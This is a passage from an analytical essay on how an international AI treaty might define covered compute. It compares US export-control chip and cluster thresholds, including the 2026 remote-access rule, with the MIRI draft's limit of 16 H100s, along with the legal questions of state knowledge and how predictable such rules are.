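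*AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reads the statement in two steps. A supplier first asks whether the customer will use the chips to train models for a party from an embargoed country. If so, that is a red flag, and the supplier must take it into account when assessing whether it knows that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. The table applies this reading to invented cases.

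| What a chip supplier learns about its cloud customer | Result |
|---|---|
| It will train a model for a French retailer | Outside the three activities |
| It will train a model for a Chinese retailer, and inquiry turns up only commercial uses | Red flag, but no licence under the catch-all clauses |
| It will train a model for a Chinese company that refuses to explain the model's use | Unresolved red flag, so the supplier risks a finding of knowledge if it goes ahead |
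| It will train a model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency | Licence required |

The third row shows why some lawyers thought BIS had done more than restate the law. Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* argued that the statement "quietly expands" the catch-all controls, because BIS had put cloud providers on notice and might now impute knowledge to them in some cases. Hughes Hubbard (2025), another law firm, expected BIS to use the "high probability" part of the definition in future enforcement. BIS had found only that training for these customers *could* enable military uses, which is much weaker than finding a high probability that a given customer's model will enable them. But a supplier that cannot find out what a model is for has little evidence to counter the warning.

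BIS also warned that it can add foreign companies to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, for training models that could support such uses, even if the companies have broken no US rule. A treaty inspectorate could hardly have a comparable power over states that had agreed to a fixed set of obligations.

The statement's definition of training shows that purpose clauses can become outdated too. BIS describes the conventional process of optimising a model on large quantities of data and sets no minimum size, so a student's project and a frontier model both qualify. Developers now also improve models by having them attempt many problems and learn from the successful attempts. Much of the computation in that process consists of running the model, as in inference. If a treaty covered compute used for training, its drafters would have to decide whether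 this computation counts and revisit the decision as methods change.

### Hardware defined by what it can build

Some treaty language refers to use but covers hardware based on what it can do, whatever anyone intends to do with it. One draft treaty for a global cap on the computation used in AI development covers "advanced hardware", which it defines as powerful chips "that can be used to build" AI systems above a danger threshold. The threshold starts at 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Above it, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards, and above 10<sup>24</sup> the treaty would ban the system. States would report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware.

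"Can be used" describes a capability, so the hospital's H100 would be advanced hardware under this definition even if the hospital never trained a model. The definition therefore lacks the main advantage of a purpose test. It also lacks the clarity of a specification test, because it does not state the number of chips or the time allowed. The draft counts 32-bit operations, and Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card can perform about 83 trillion of these per second. One card running at that speed would pass 10<sup>21</sup> operations in about 140 days. Much slower chips could also do it if an owner linked enough of them. The word "powerful" would have to exclude these cases, but the draft does not define it.

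The draft also has a purpose-like element, because its bans and safeguards apply to the AI systems that developers build. It uses hardware to help inspectors find places where someone could build a forbidden system. This approach is sensible, but the hardware definition would work better if it included a number. The draft provides for no binding ruling, so parties that disagreed about which chips count could only consult and negotiate.

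### Whose knowledge would count under a treaty

Catch-all clauses in export controls depend on what the seller knows about the buyer's intended use. They work partly because the buyer and seller are separate parties. The seller keeps contracts and emails that its own government can demand, and it can lose its export privileges over a customer's plans. Under a treaty, many chip owners would run their own chips and so would know the intended use. The doctrine that treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge would therefore matter little for them, but it would be hard to determine what the operator's government knew.

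The treaty could treat a state as knowing whatever any of its officials knows. A government could not then escape responsibility by keeping its intelligence service's findings from the ministry that reports to the inspectorate. But foreign inspectors would seldom see the files needed to prove what an official knew, which is part of the wider problem of proving a state's purpose. Alternatively, the treaty could count only the knowledge of one designated authority. That would leave a clear paper record, but a government could keep unwelcome information from the authority, a form of self-blinding by the state. BIS's approach to companies suggests that the treaty could require every ministry to pass relevant information to the authority and treat a failure to do so as a breach in itself.

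A treaty could also create a record of what a state knew by adapting the EU rule that exporters must notify the authority if they become aware of a forbidden use. National law could require developers to notify the authority before any training run above a stated size, and the treaty could treat the state as knowing what each notice said from the day it arrived. This would not catch developers who stayed silent, particularly at their government's request.

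The "is informed" letter may transfer best to a treaty, because nobody has to prove a state of mind. The inspectorate could notify a party that it had grounds to think a particular site was training a forbidden model. The party would then have to investigate and report, whatever it had known before. The parties would have to agree who could send such letters and on what evidence, and each would worry that its rivals might use them to harass its laboratories. The European model is little help here, since each member state notifies its own companies and may withhold sensitive details from the others.

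Drafters also have to decide what a state must do once it knows. Lawyers distinguish a duty of conduct, which requires reasonable efforts, from a duty of result, which a state breaches if the forbidden thing happens. In its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide is a duty of conduct, and that it begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. That threshold resembles the "reasonable person" standard that BIS proposed and never adopted, and it makes ignorance harder for a government to claim than US export law does for a company.

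The compute-cap draft leans towards a duty of conduct. Each state "undertakes to prohibit" the development and use of systems above the cap and to take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty. If a company secretly trained a forbidden model, its state could argue that it had complied by passing the law and enforcing it in good faith. Under a duty of result, the state would be in breach even if it had not known about the training run, and inspectors would only need to show that the run took place.

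A breach of a duty of result is much easier to prove than a breach of a duty of conduct, but a duty of result would discourage honesty. The same draft requires states to report evidence of dangerous AI development, and under a duty of result, a government that reported an illegal run on its territory would be confessing to a breach. A duty of result makes more sense for a state's own agencies and the laboratories it controls, because the government can hardly claim that they deceived it. For private developers, a duty of conduct with a "should have known" standard would preserve the incentive to report.

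### The burden on harmless users

Supporters of purpose clauses claim that such clauses spare people who do nothing dangerous. The White House made a similar promise in 1991, saying the new catch-all rules would "not unfairly restrict legitimate commerce". The claim has some support, because exporters need not check what a customer tells them unless there is a red flag. A university that buys ordinary computers for ordinary research will usually notice no effect from the rules.

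However, a purpose test requires somebody to establish which users are harmless. When Fitzwater announced the initiative in 1990, he also reported that the president had approved several sales of high-performance computers to Brazil, India and China. The approvals came with "stringent safeguards" to ensure that the buyers used the machines only for peaceful civilian purposes.

The guidance that BIS published alongside its 2025 policy statement added 11 red flags and seven recommended checks, by Hughes Hubbard's count. It is a red flag if a cloud provider, wherever it is based, cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. The guidance also calls for extra scrutiny of data centres with the infrastructure to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers, enough for several thousand H100s, whoever owns them. Suppliers check a customer's headquarters or a building's power supply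 instead of the intended use because they can look these up, but they usually cannot learn what a finished model will do.

These substitutes are crude. A Chinese retailer that trains a model to recommend shoes raises the same initial flag as a military contractor. When the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote its November 2026 rule on remote access, which has no weapons condition, it had to exempt commercial recommender systems by name. Suppliers also have a reason to be overcautious, because refusing a doubtful customer loses them one sale, while a mistaken sale can lead to prosecution. Some harmless customers will probably lose access even though no regulator decided that they should.

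A treaty would have similar trouble with small users. If it covered all compute used for "training AI models", it would include a student with one H100, whom nobody wants to inspect. To exclude the student, drafters would have to add a minimum size, as the MIRI draft does by requiring permission only for training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations. One H100 would take about four months to reach that threshold, on the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use. Most student projects would stay well below it, but an inspector who doubted an owner's word would still need to see the machine's records.

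## Defining covered compute by the size of the cluster

Drafters can also define covered compute solely by a minimum cluster size. This definition covers a data centre with 5,000 H100s but not a student with one, regardless of how they use the chips.

### The case for a cluster test

Training a large model requires so much arithmetic that it would take impractically long with few chips. The largest training runs known in 2025 used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 trains at half its peak 8-bit speed, or roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At that rate, one H100 would need about 16,000 years for such a run, and 100,000 H100s would need about two months. The chips also have to exchange partial results throughout, so developers usually put them in one building or join them with very fast links. Distributed training, which spreads one run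 over several sites joined by ordinary network links, reduces the need for a single site but still requires about as many chips in total.

The size of a connected group of chips is therefore a good sign of what its owner could train, and inspectors can measure it without asking about the owner's plans. A definition based on size also handles two cases better than a specification test does. It excludes the hospital with one H100 and covers the data centre with 33,000 H20s, which the US chip entry misses.

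The main drawback of a cluster test is that it does not distinguish training from inference, so it also covers the enormous clusters that companies run just to serve users. How much this matters depends on the consequences of coverage. When an export control covers a harmless data centre, its owner may not get the chips. Under the MIRI draft, the owner of a covered cluster has to declare it and admit inspectors, who establish whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. The owner can go on running existing models.

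Drafters of a cluster test have to choose a unit for adding up chips, decide which chips count as one cluster, and set a size threshold. The two US versions and the MIRI draft differ greatly on these points.

### Why US law treats size as an end use

BIS places both of its cluster controls in Part 744 of its regulations, among the end-use and end-user controls and close to the catch-all clauses on weapons. This placement makes sense from the seller's position, even though the controls depend on a number. An exporter can read a chip's TPP off a data sheet, but the size of the cluster depends on the customer's plans. If a Chinese university that already has 2,600 H100s orders 500 more, nothing about the 500 chips shows that they will take the cluster past a limit of 3,000. BIS therefore makes the licence requirement depend on the exporter's knowledge, defined broadly to include awareness of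 a high probability.

Under a treaty, the state where a cluster is located would report it and inspectors could count the chips, so the seller's knowledge would not matter. A cluster test would then work much like a specification test applied to a site. It works differently when the chips are in several places, because inspectors then have to find out whether the owner uses them together.

### The supercomputer control of October 2022

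The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced its first cluster control in the same 2022 rule that added AI chips to its list. The rule defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical peak performance of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or at least 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

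The volume corresponds to 400 racks, each 4 feet by 4 feet and 6.5 feet high, covering 6,400 square feet of floor, or a hall about 24 metres square. It may include the empty space between racks, and adjacent storeys if the system occupies more than one.

An H100 performs about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so the 200-petaflop limit corresponds to about 3,000 H100s:

200,000 trillion ÷ 67 trillion ≈ 2,985

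These chips would fill about 375 standard eight-chip servers. Even with only one server in each rack position, the servers would fit inside the volume, so the space limit excludes few ordinary AI clusters.

The BIS limit is a poor measure of AI hardware because it uses number formats suited to scientific simulation. Under the TPP formula, 100 petaflops at 64 bits and 200 petaflops at 32 bits both come to 6.4 million. Dividing that by the H100's TPP of 15,840 gives about 400 chips, but this understates how many H100s it takes to reach the limit. The H100's TPP is based on its 16-bit speed, which is far higher than bit length alone would predict. At 32 bits, its speed multiplied by bit length is only about 2,140. If BIS had set the limit at 6.4 million TPP instead, it would have covered H100 clusters as small as about one-seventh the size.

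The ratio also varies between chips. The H20 performs about 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 4,500 H20s would make a supercomputer under the rule, although their combined TPP equals that of only about 680 H100s. A treaty that copied this definition would therefore let some owners hold more than four times as much AI computing power as others before it covered them.

The control applies when an exporter knows that an item will be used, directly or indirectly, to design, build, operate, install or repair a supercomputer in China, or that it will go into a component for one. It therefore covers spare parts as well as new chips. Exporters can normally send some older controlled chips to China as replacement parts without applying for a licence, but BIS allows no such exception for supercomputer parts. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, except for certain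 customers headquartered in the United States or friendly countries.

BIS expected about five additional licence applications a year under this control, compared with about 1,600 under the new chip list. BIS therefore seems to have relied mainly on the list and kept the cluster control for cases that the list missed. The H20 became such a case in 2025, when the government cited the supercomputer risk in its notice to Nvidia.

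### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The 2022 control covers only machines in China, so a Chinese company that could not import H100s could still rent them in a data centre abroad. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not apply to supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned cloud suppliers about models with weapons or military-intelligence uses but did not restrict ordinary commercial rental.

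The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its restrictions on shipping chips. Under an executive order, the agency now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

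Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send chips from the AI-chip entry, or computers that contain them, to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will give certain customers access to more than 12 million TPP. These customers are companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, and companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. In H100s the threshold is:

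12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 757.6

Access to 757 H100s is therefore below the threshold and access to 758 is above it.

The 12 million TPP threshold applies to the computing power these customers can reach, whatever the size of the data centre. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 500 of them to a Chinese company without crossing the threshold, while an operator with only 800 would cross it by renting them all to that company. An operator therefore has to know who owns its customers as well as how many chips each one uses.

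BIS also stopped using a fixed volume to decide which chips count together. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning facilities that their operator has networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two separate sites with 400 H100s each would stay below the threshold, but if they were linked in this way and used all their chips to serve Chinese customers, the total would be 12.67 million TPP. The firm advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might add them together, and to consider keeping computing power for customers from the listed countries separate from the rest.

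A data centre can come under the control after it has bought its chips. If it later begins to supply more than the threshold amount to these customers, the owner, operator or anyone else making the transfer needs a licence, even if they had no role in the original sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave data centres already above the threshold 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions, which creates uncertainty about contracts their owners signed under the old rules. BIS reviews applications case by case.

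The exemption for commercial recommender systems depends on what the chips are used for. Online retailers and social media companies use these systems to choose which products or posts to show each person, and BIS considers that the systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 2,000 H100s abroad for such a system without triggering the requirement. The same chips could train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running. Apart from this exemption, the threshold applies whatever the customer does with the chips. The 2025 policy statement concerned only training, but BIS designed the new rule to limit computing power that companies could use for "training or running" advanced models.

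The rule also depends on a specification test, because it controls only chips in the AI-chip entry and products containing them. The H20 is outside that entry, so shipping H20s to a foreign data centre that serves Chinese customers would not require a licence under this rule. A treaty that copied the size threshold but applied it to all AI chips would cover more compute.

### MIRI's covered chip cluster

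The MIRI draft applies to every state that joins, so its definition does not depend on customers or destinations. Scher and colleagues define a *covered chip cluster* as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more computing capacity or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 253,440, or 253,184 using the paper's slightly lower figure for an H100, and 1,280 gigabytes of memory, at 80 gigabytes each.

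Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are physically in the same place.
- The total bandwidth between the separate machines that hold them is more than 25 gigabits per second.
- Someone has networked them to perform workloads together.

In the draft's examples, three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are a covered cluster because they contain 24 chips, but two are not because they contain exactly 16 and the definition requires more than 16. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, is covered, and so is Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Huawei AI chips.

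The condition on location is the simplest to check, since inspectors only have to count what is in a building. It also covers unconnected hardware. The MIRI draft's definition of AI chips includes GPUs and hardware that owners could effectively repurpose for AI, so 50 boxed RTX 4090 gaming cards in a shop's storeroom, with a combined TPP of about 264,000, would be a covered cluster. The shop's owner would have to move them to a declared facility. Drafters could exclude sealed retail stock and rely instead on the draft's separate requirement that states make reasonable efforts to monitor the sale and accumulation of chips.

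Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so people with powerful computers at home would not form a cluster by accident. But they add up the bandwidth between machines, so thirty homes with connections of 1 gigabit per second might exceed the threshold. A final text would have to specify how inspectors should measure bandwidth, perhaps by using the bandwidth available to each machine.

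The condition on joint workloads sets no minimum connection speed. It could cover 20 H100s in 20 cities if their owners used them to train one model over ordinary connections. But the condition depends on how the owners use the chips, so inspectors cannot check it by counting them. The American rule on linked data centres is similar in this respect.

Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to make illicit distributed training harder. The version on the book's website does not include it. The limit has a large effect on chips with a lot of memory but low arithmetic speed. An H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them exceed the memory limit, while it takes 107 to exceed the limit on computing capacity.

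Read literally, the definition's phrase "any set of AI chips" includes unconnected chips, such as those of 17 unrelated hospitals with one H100 each. Scher and colleagues clearly do not intend this, since their draft leaves small, unconnected holdings alone. A treaty should state that unconnected chips in different places do not count as one set.

Owners of covered clusters keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, with inspectors present. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this especially burdensome, because cloud customers already work this way.

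### How MIRI arrives at 16

The number follows mainly from the limit on training. Scher and colleagues want to make it impractical for anyone to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level at which their draft bans training, on chips that inspectors never see. The time a cluster needs is the number of operations divided by the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed it reaches. For H100s with a peak of about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second, running at half speed, this comes to:

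time to 10<sup>24</sup> operations ≈ 32 years ÷ number of H100s

Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the scale at which training is banned, which Scher and colleagues consider long enough to make a banned run "somewhat impractical". The same chips would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the level above which developers need permission, in 7.3 days. Owners of undeclared chips could easily break this lower limit, and Scher and colleagues accept this because they think training on that scale probably poses little risk.

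The calculation uses 8-bit speed because the draft counts operations in the developer's number format or as 16-bit equivalents, whichever gives the higher total. A developer therefore cannot halve the count by training with lower-precision numbers.

There are three other reasons for a limit of about this size. Few individuals own 16 H100s, so the limit would rarely affect hobbyists. Scher and colleagues also think that training on 16 H100s is safe enough when combined with their ban on research into better methods. Finally, states have to be able to find the clusters they promise to declare. The drafters estimate that a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

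The last consideration favours a higher number, and the concern about secret training favours a lower one. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* notes in a footnote that 16 is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe, and that the inspectorate might have to lower the limit to 8, which would double the time needed for a banned run to four years. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the inspectorate could change the number immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless approved by the treaty's executive council, where the United States and China would each have a veto.

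The drafters also consider introducing the definition in stages to match what inspectors can find. States might declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days, with the threshold continuing to fall in stages to 16. But this would give owners of smaller sites more time to hide their chips.

The cluster-size threshold depends on the research ban, because better training methods would make every cluster more capable. If the operations needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor would fall at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and fewer than 2 after two. After four years it would be about a fifth of an H100, which is less than one RTX 4090, so inspectors would have to monitor home computers.

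### Why the thresholds differ so much

The table compares the definitions on MIRI's assumption that chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed. The last column uses the size of the largest known runs of 2025.

| Definition | Limit as written | H100s | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supercomputer control, 2022 | 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet | about 3,000 | about 4 days | about 5 years |
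| US remote-access rule, 2026 | more than 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | about 15 days | about 21 years |
| MIRI draft | more than 16 H100-equivalents | 17 | just under 2 years | about 940 years |

The American remote-access threshold is about 47 times MIRI's (12,000,000 versus 253,440), mostly because the two are meant to prevent different things. MIRI wants to stop anyone in the world from completing a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while BIS wants to stop foreign rivals from renting enough computing power abroad to train or run advanced models. With 757 H100s, a Chinese company would need about two weeks to finish a run that MIRI would ban, but two decades to match the largest runs of 2025. BIS can tolerate the smaller run because Chinese developers have already trained models of that size, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

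The rules surrounding the two thresholds also differ. American exporters already need a licence to send covered chips to China, so the 12 million threshold only limits one way around that control. In the MIRI draft, inspectors see little of the hardware below the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

BIS also differs from MIRI in relying on exporters and data centre operators to investigate their customers. If BIS had set the threshold at 16 H100s, which is two rented servers, operators would have had to trace the ownership of many small customers. MIRI assigns this work to inspectors and to states, which have registers, sales records and police powers.

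BIS has used quite different thresholds in different settings. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, reported that the agency's worldwide licensing rule of January 2025 contained an exception for shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to any one recipient, on the grounds that such volumes posed no significant risk to national security. That is about 1,700 H100s a year, more than twice the amount in the 2026 rule. The exception did not apply to China or other arms-embargoed countries, so the agency was willing to accept larger clusters for customers it trusted more. A treaty among equals could hardly vary its threshold in this way, because each party would want its rivals' threshold to be no higher than its own.

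### Whether 16 is too low

Sixteen H100s, a tiny fraction of what frontier developers use, would need about 1,000 years to repeat the largest training runs of 2025, and those runs did not cause a catastrophe. A critic could reasonably conclude that the treaty should exempt larger groups of chips. Even if better methods cut the operations needed for a model of that quality tenfold, 64 H100s would still need about 25 years to train one, which is probably longer than the treaty would last.

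The drafters' answer is that their limit on training is 10<sup>24</sup>, which is 500 times lower than 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. They set it low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take, and because they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. They also want a margin in case methods improve despite the research ban. Since 64 H100s could reach the limit in six months, a group of 16 is not so small by comparison.

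The disagreement is therefore mostly about the limit on training. If the parties raised that limit to 10<sup>25</sup>, they could raise the cluster threshold to 160 H100s and a secret banned run would still take two years. Critics who accept the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> have a weaker case for a higher cluster threshold, since they would have to argue that six months is enough time for other states to discover a secret run.

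A more practical objection is that 16 H100-equivalents is becoming an ordinary purchase. One server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, a successor to the H100, has a TPP of at least 288,000, so a university department that bought one would own a covered cluster. The drafters' argument that hobbyists will not reach the threshold by accident holds for now, but it hardly applies to laboratories, hospitals and small companies, which would have to declare the server or move it to a monitored site.

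Raising the threshold to 64 would exempt these owners but wouldn't make the inspectors' search much easier, because groups of fewer than 100 chips are already hard to find. Raising it to 1,000 would help the inspectors much more, but owners of undeclared clusters could then complete a banned run in 12 days.

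## Can a party know in advance what is covered

A university that wants to buy a server with eight B200 chips can quickly work out that the server would be a covered cluster under the MIRI draft. Supporters of numerical definitions think a treaty has to offer this certainty, because companies plan chips and data centres years ahead and governments must write the definition into their own law. Critics reply that regulators revise the numbers so often that a firm can be sure what is covered only until the next revision, whereas a clause about purpose can keep the same wording for decades. US export controls provide evidence against both positions.

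### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the law professor Louis Kaplow, gives a general account of this choice. It distinguishes laws by when officials settle their content. Officials settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court settles much of the content afterwards. A rule takes more work to write because the drafters have to investigate the details in advance, while a standard takes more work to apply because drivers have to predict what a court would decide.

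Whether a rule written in advance is better than case-by-case judgment depends largely on how often the law applies. A rule that costs F more to write and saves c each time someone applies it recovers its extra cost after F ÷ c applications. A definition of covered compute would apply to millions of chips, which favours a rule. Very large training runs are much rarer, so an inspectorate could judge them one by one.

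Frequent revision weakens the case for a rule. If drafters have to rewrite it every T years and people apply it n times a year, the rule pays only if:

n × T × c > F

The longer a threshold lasts, the more time there is to recover its cost. When it changes, firms also lose whatever they invested based on the old number.

The distinction between rules and standards doesn't exactly match the one between specification-based and end-use-based tests. The MIRI draft's permission requirement for training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations is a rule, even though it concerns purpose. The US specification test includes a standard, since it asks whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres.

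### Caution under end-use controls

When firms cannot tell exactly what a rule prohibits, they tend to avoid lawful activity too. The October 2022 US controls barred Americans from supporting Chinese factories that made advanced chips, so a supplier had to know what each factory produced. Within a week, ASML told its American staff to stop serving all customers in China while it worked out which factories the rule affected, although much of the halted work was probably lawful.

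Numerical limits can cause similar trouble if their terms are vague. The same package of controls, for example, left exporters without a definition of "operation." Firms often respond by asking for more detail. The Bureau of Industry and Security added its due-diligence procedures for chip fabricators in January 2025 after requests from the public. In Kaplow's terms, the companies wanted the agency to bear more of the cost of specifying the rules in advance.

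### Remote computing from 2009 to 2026

Renting out a chip does not move the hardware, so a government that wants to restrict rental has to regulate what owners do with their chips. For 17 years American companies thought they knew how the export rules treated rental. In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the rules applied to selling computing capacity over a network, and BIS (2009) answered in an advisory opinion the following January. According to the lawyer DeButts (2014), the service was outside the rules as long as the provider did not export controlled software or technology.

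The opinion left more questions open than it seemed to. In *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing*, the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) noted that BIS had by then addressed only a few scenarios and had put the burden of compliance on the customer instead of the provider. When asked about online shops whose customers use software without downloading it, BIS (2014) kept to its earlier reading. DeButts thought this completed the explanation of how such providers could lawfully serve customers abroad.

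In September 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still flagged restrictions on cloud access as a future possibility. It reported that the export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that power. BIS filed its remote-access rule on 16 November without waiting for the bill, and the rule took effect three days later. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and helped write the rule, so a company that had studied only BIS's opinions had little warning of it. Morrison Foerster says that companies had generally anticipated some of the revisions but not others.

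Wiley judges in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the new rule materially narrows the exemption for remote computing but does not overturn it. Under the 2009 reasoning, a provider can still rent any number of chips to a French company, as long as the company has no Chinese parent.

It is harder to establish what the law was before November. According to Wiley, US controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries to which the chips could not be exported without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The rule also contains assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that served Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster describes these assertions as significant but contestable. An operator that signed a Chinese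 tenant in 2025 may therefore have to argue about whether it complied with the 2025 rules, as well as adapt to the 2026 rules.

A simpler requirement became uncertain merely because BIS moved it. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with Chinese headquarters, even if the company's office is in another country. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. More than a year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it still applied. The requirement concerned neither performance nor purpose, so a treaty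 with good definitions could have the same problem if its parties amended it carelessly.

### The commercial reaction to the November rule

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, collects early reports of the rule's effects. It relays a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. It also relays reports that Dell and Supermicro have told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order, that some operators that had taken on Chinese customers are looking for buyers for their Nvidia hardware, and that banks have paused lending for similar projects. SemiAnalysis estimates that the rule has delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business, according to a news summary (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026).

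These reports are weak evidence that end-use controls are unpredictable. The same rule introduced a licence requirement for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whatever the buyer does with them. A server maker that stops shipping to Malaysia may understand that requirement well. Operators who sell their chips because of Chinese tenants are reacting to the end-use control, but some may be so far above its threshold of 12 million TPP that they have no doubt it applies. The $12.58 billion estimate does not separate these effects from over-caution, and it covers barely two weeks.

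### How long a number lasts

The US government had used performance thresholds for decades before it controlled AI chips. For more than ten years it rated computers by *composite theoretical performance*, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The main national-security level was 260 MTOPS until 1998, when it rose to 2,000, and further increases followed.

Officials sometimes forgot to update the other numbers in the regulations. BIS (2006) admits that a figure of 500 MTOPS in a separate licensing procedure had been "repeatedly overlooked" while the main level rose. Another threshold, for a minor class of controls, was still 6 MTOPS in 2006, about the speed of an Intel 386, a 1985 processor.

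The formula was also outdated. It counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to perform in large quantities for sound and video, so ordinary machines scored close to the specialised vector supercomputers that worried defence officials. Experts had proposed alternatives since 1999, including a simple count of processors and measures of memory or connection speed. BIS reports that each was difficult to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

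The replacement, *adjusted peak performance*, counts only operations on 64-bit numbers and multiplies them by a weight:

adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second

A computer's score is its speed, in trillions of 64-bit operations per second, multiplied by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. In 2006, BIS set the control limit at a score of 0.75 to capture the kind of high-end machine the Department of Defense used for advanced research. A non-vector computer reached that limit at 2.5 trillion operations per second, and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. One H100 performs about 34 trillion, so even with the lower weight it would score about 10, or 13 times the 2006 limit. BIS has had to raise the limit several times since.

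Officials set some of the new levels only high enough to last a short time. They set the basic level for computer software and technology at 0.04 because manufacturers expected to be selling chips that scored 0.0384 by the end of 2007, less than two years after the rule took effect.

| From | What US controls measured | Main threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1998 | A computer's MTOPS | 260 |
| 1998 | A computer's MTOPS | 2,000 |
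| 2006 | A computer's adjusted peak performance | 0.75 |
| October 2022 | An AI chip's speed times bit length, and its link speed | 4,800, and 600 gigabytes per second |
| October 2023 | An AI chip's TPP and performance density | 4,800, or a lower TPP with a high density |

BIS has changed its treatment of short numbers as well as its thresholds. In 2006 it dropped short numbers from its performance metric because they inflated the scores of harmless machines, but it brought them back in 2022 because AI training turned out to depend on 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. A treaty drafter who wanted a lasting definition of dangerous computing in 2006 would have chosen a formula that left out most of the arithmetic an H100 does.

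Still, the critics overstate how quickly the numbers change. The 2022 metric lasted only 13 months, and after it was replaced, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, relayed press reports that exporters should expect updates at least once a year. Updates did follow, and Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a series of new rules around the change of administration. But none of the updates changed the chip thresholds of October 2023, which after three years are one of the most stable parts of the system.

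### The H20 letter

In April 2025 Nvidia had reason to believe that it could sell the H20 in China, since the chip was just outside the published entry. On 9 April the government sent Nvidia a letter imposing a new licence requirement. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The limit was thus defined by Nvidia's own product rather than by a figure in any regulation. Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments, and eventually recorded about $4.5 billion. In July the company said the government had assured it that licences would be granted.

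The published threshold protected Nvidia only as long as the US government was content with it, which is a fair criticism of specification tests. But the government left the threshold unchanged and restricted the chip anyway by citing the supercomputer risk, which is an end-use concern. A threshold gives a company certainty only if no other clause can bring a chip that falls below it back under control. The US regulations have never offered such a safe harbour, and treaty drafters who add a purpose clause to a chip threshold would have to decide whether to offer one.

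### Amendment and notice

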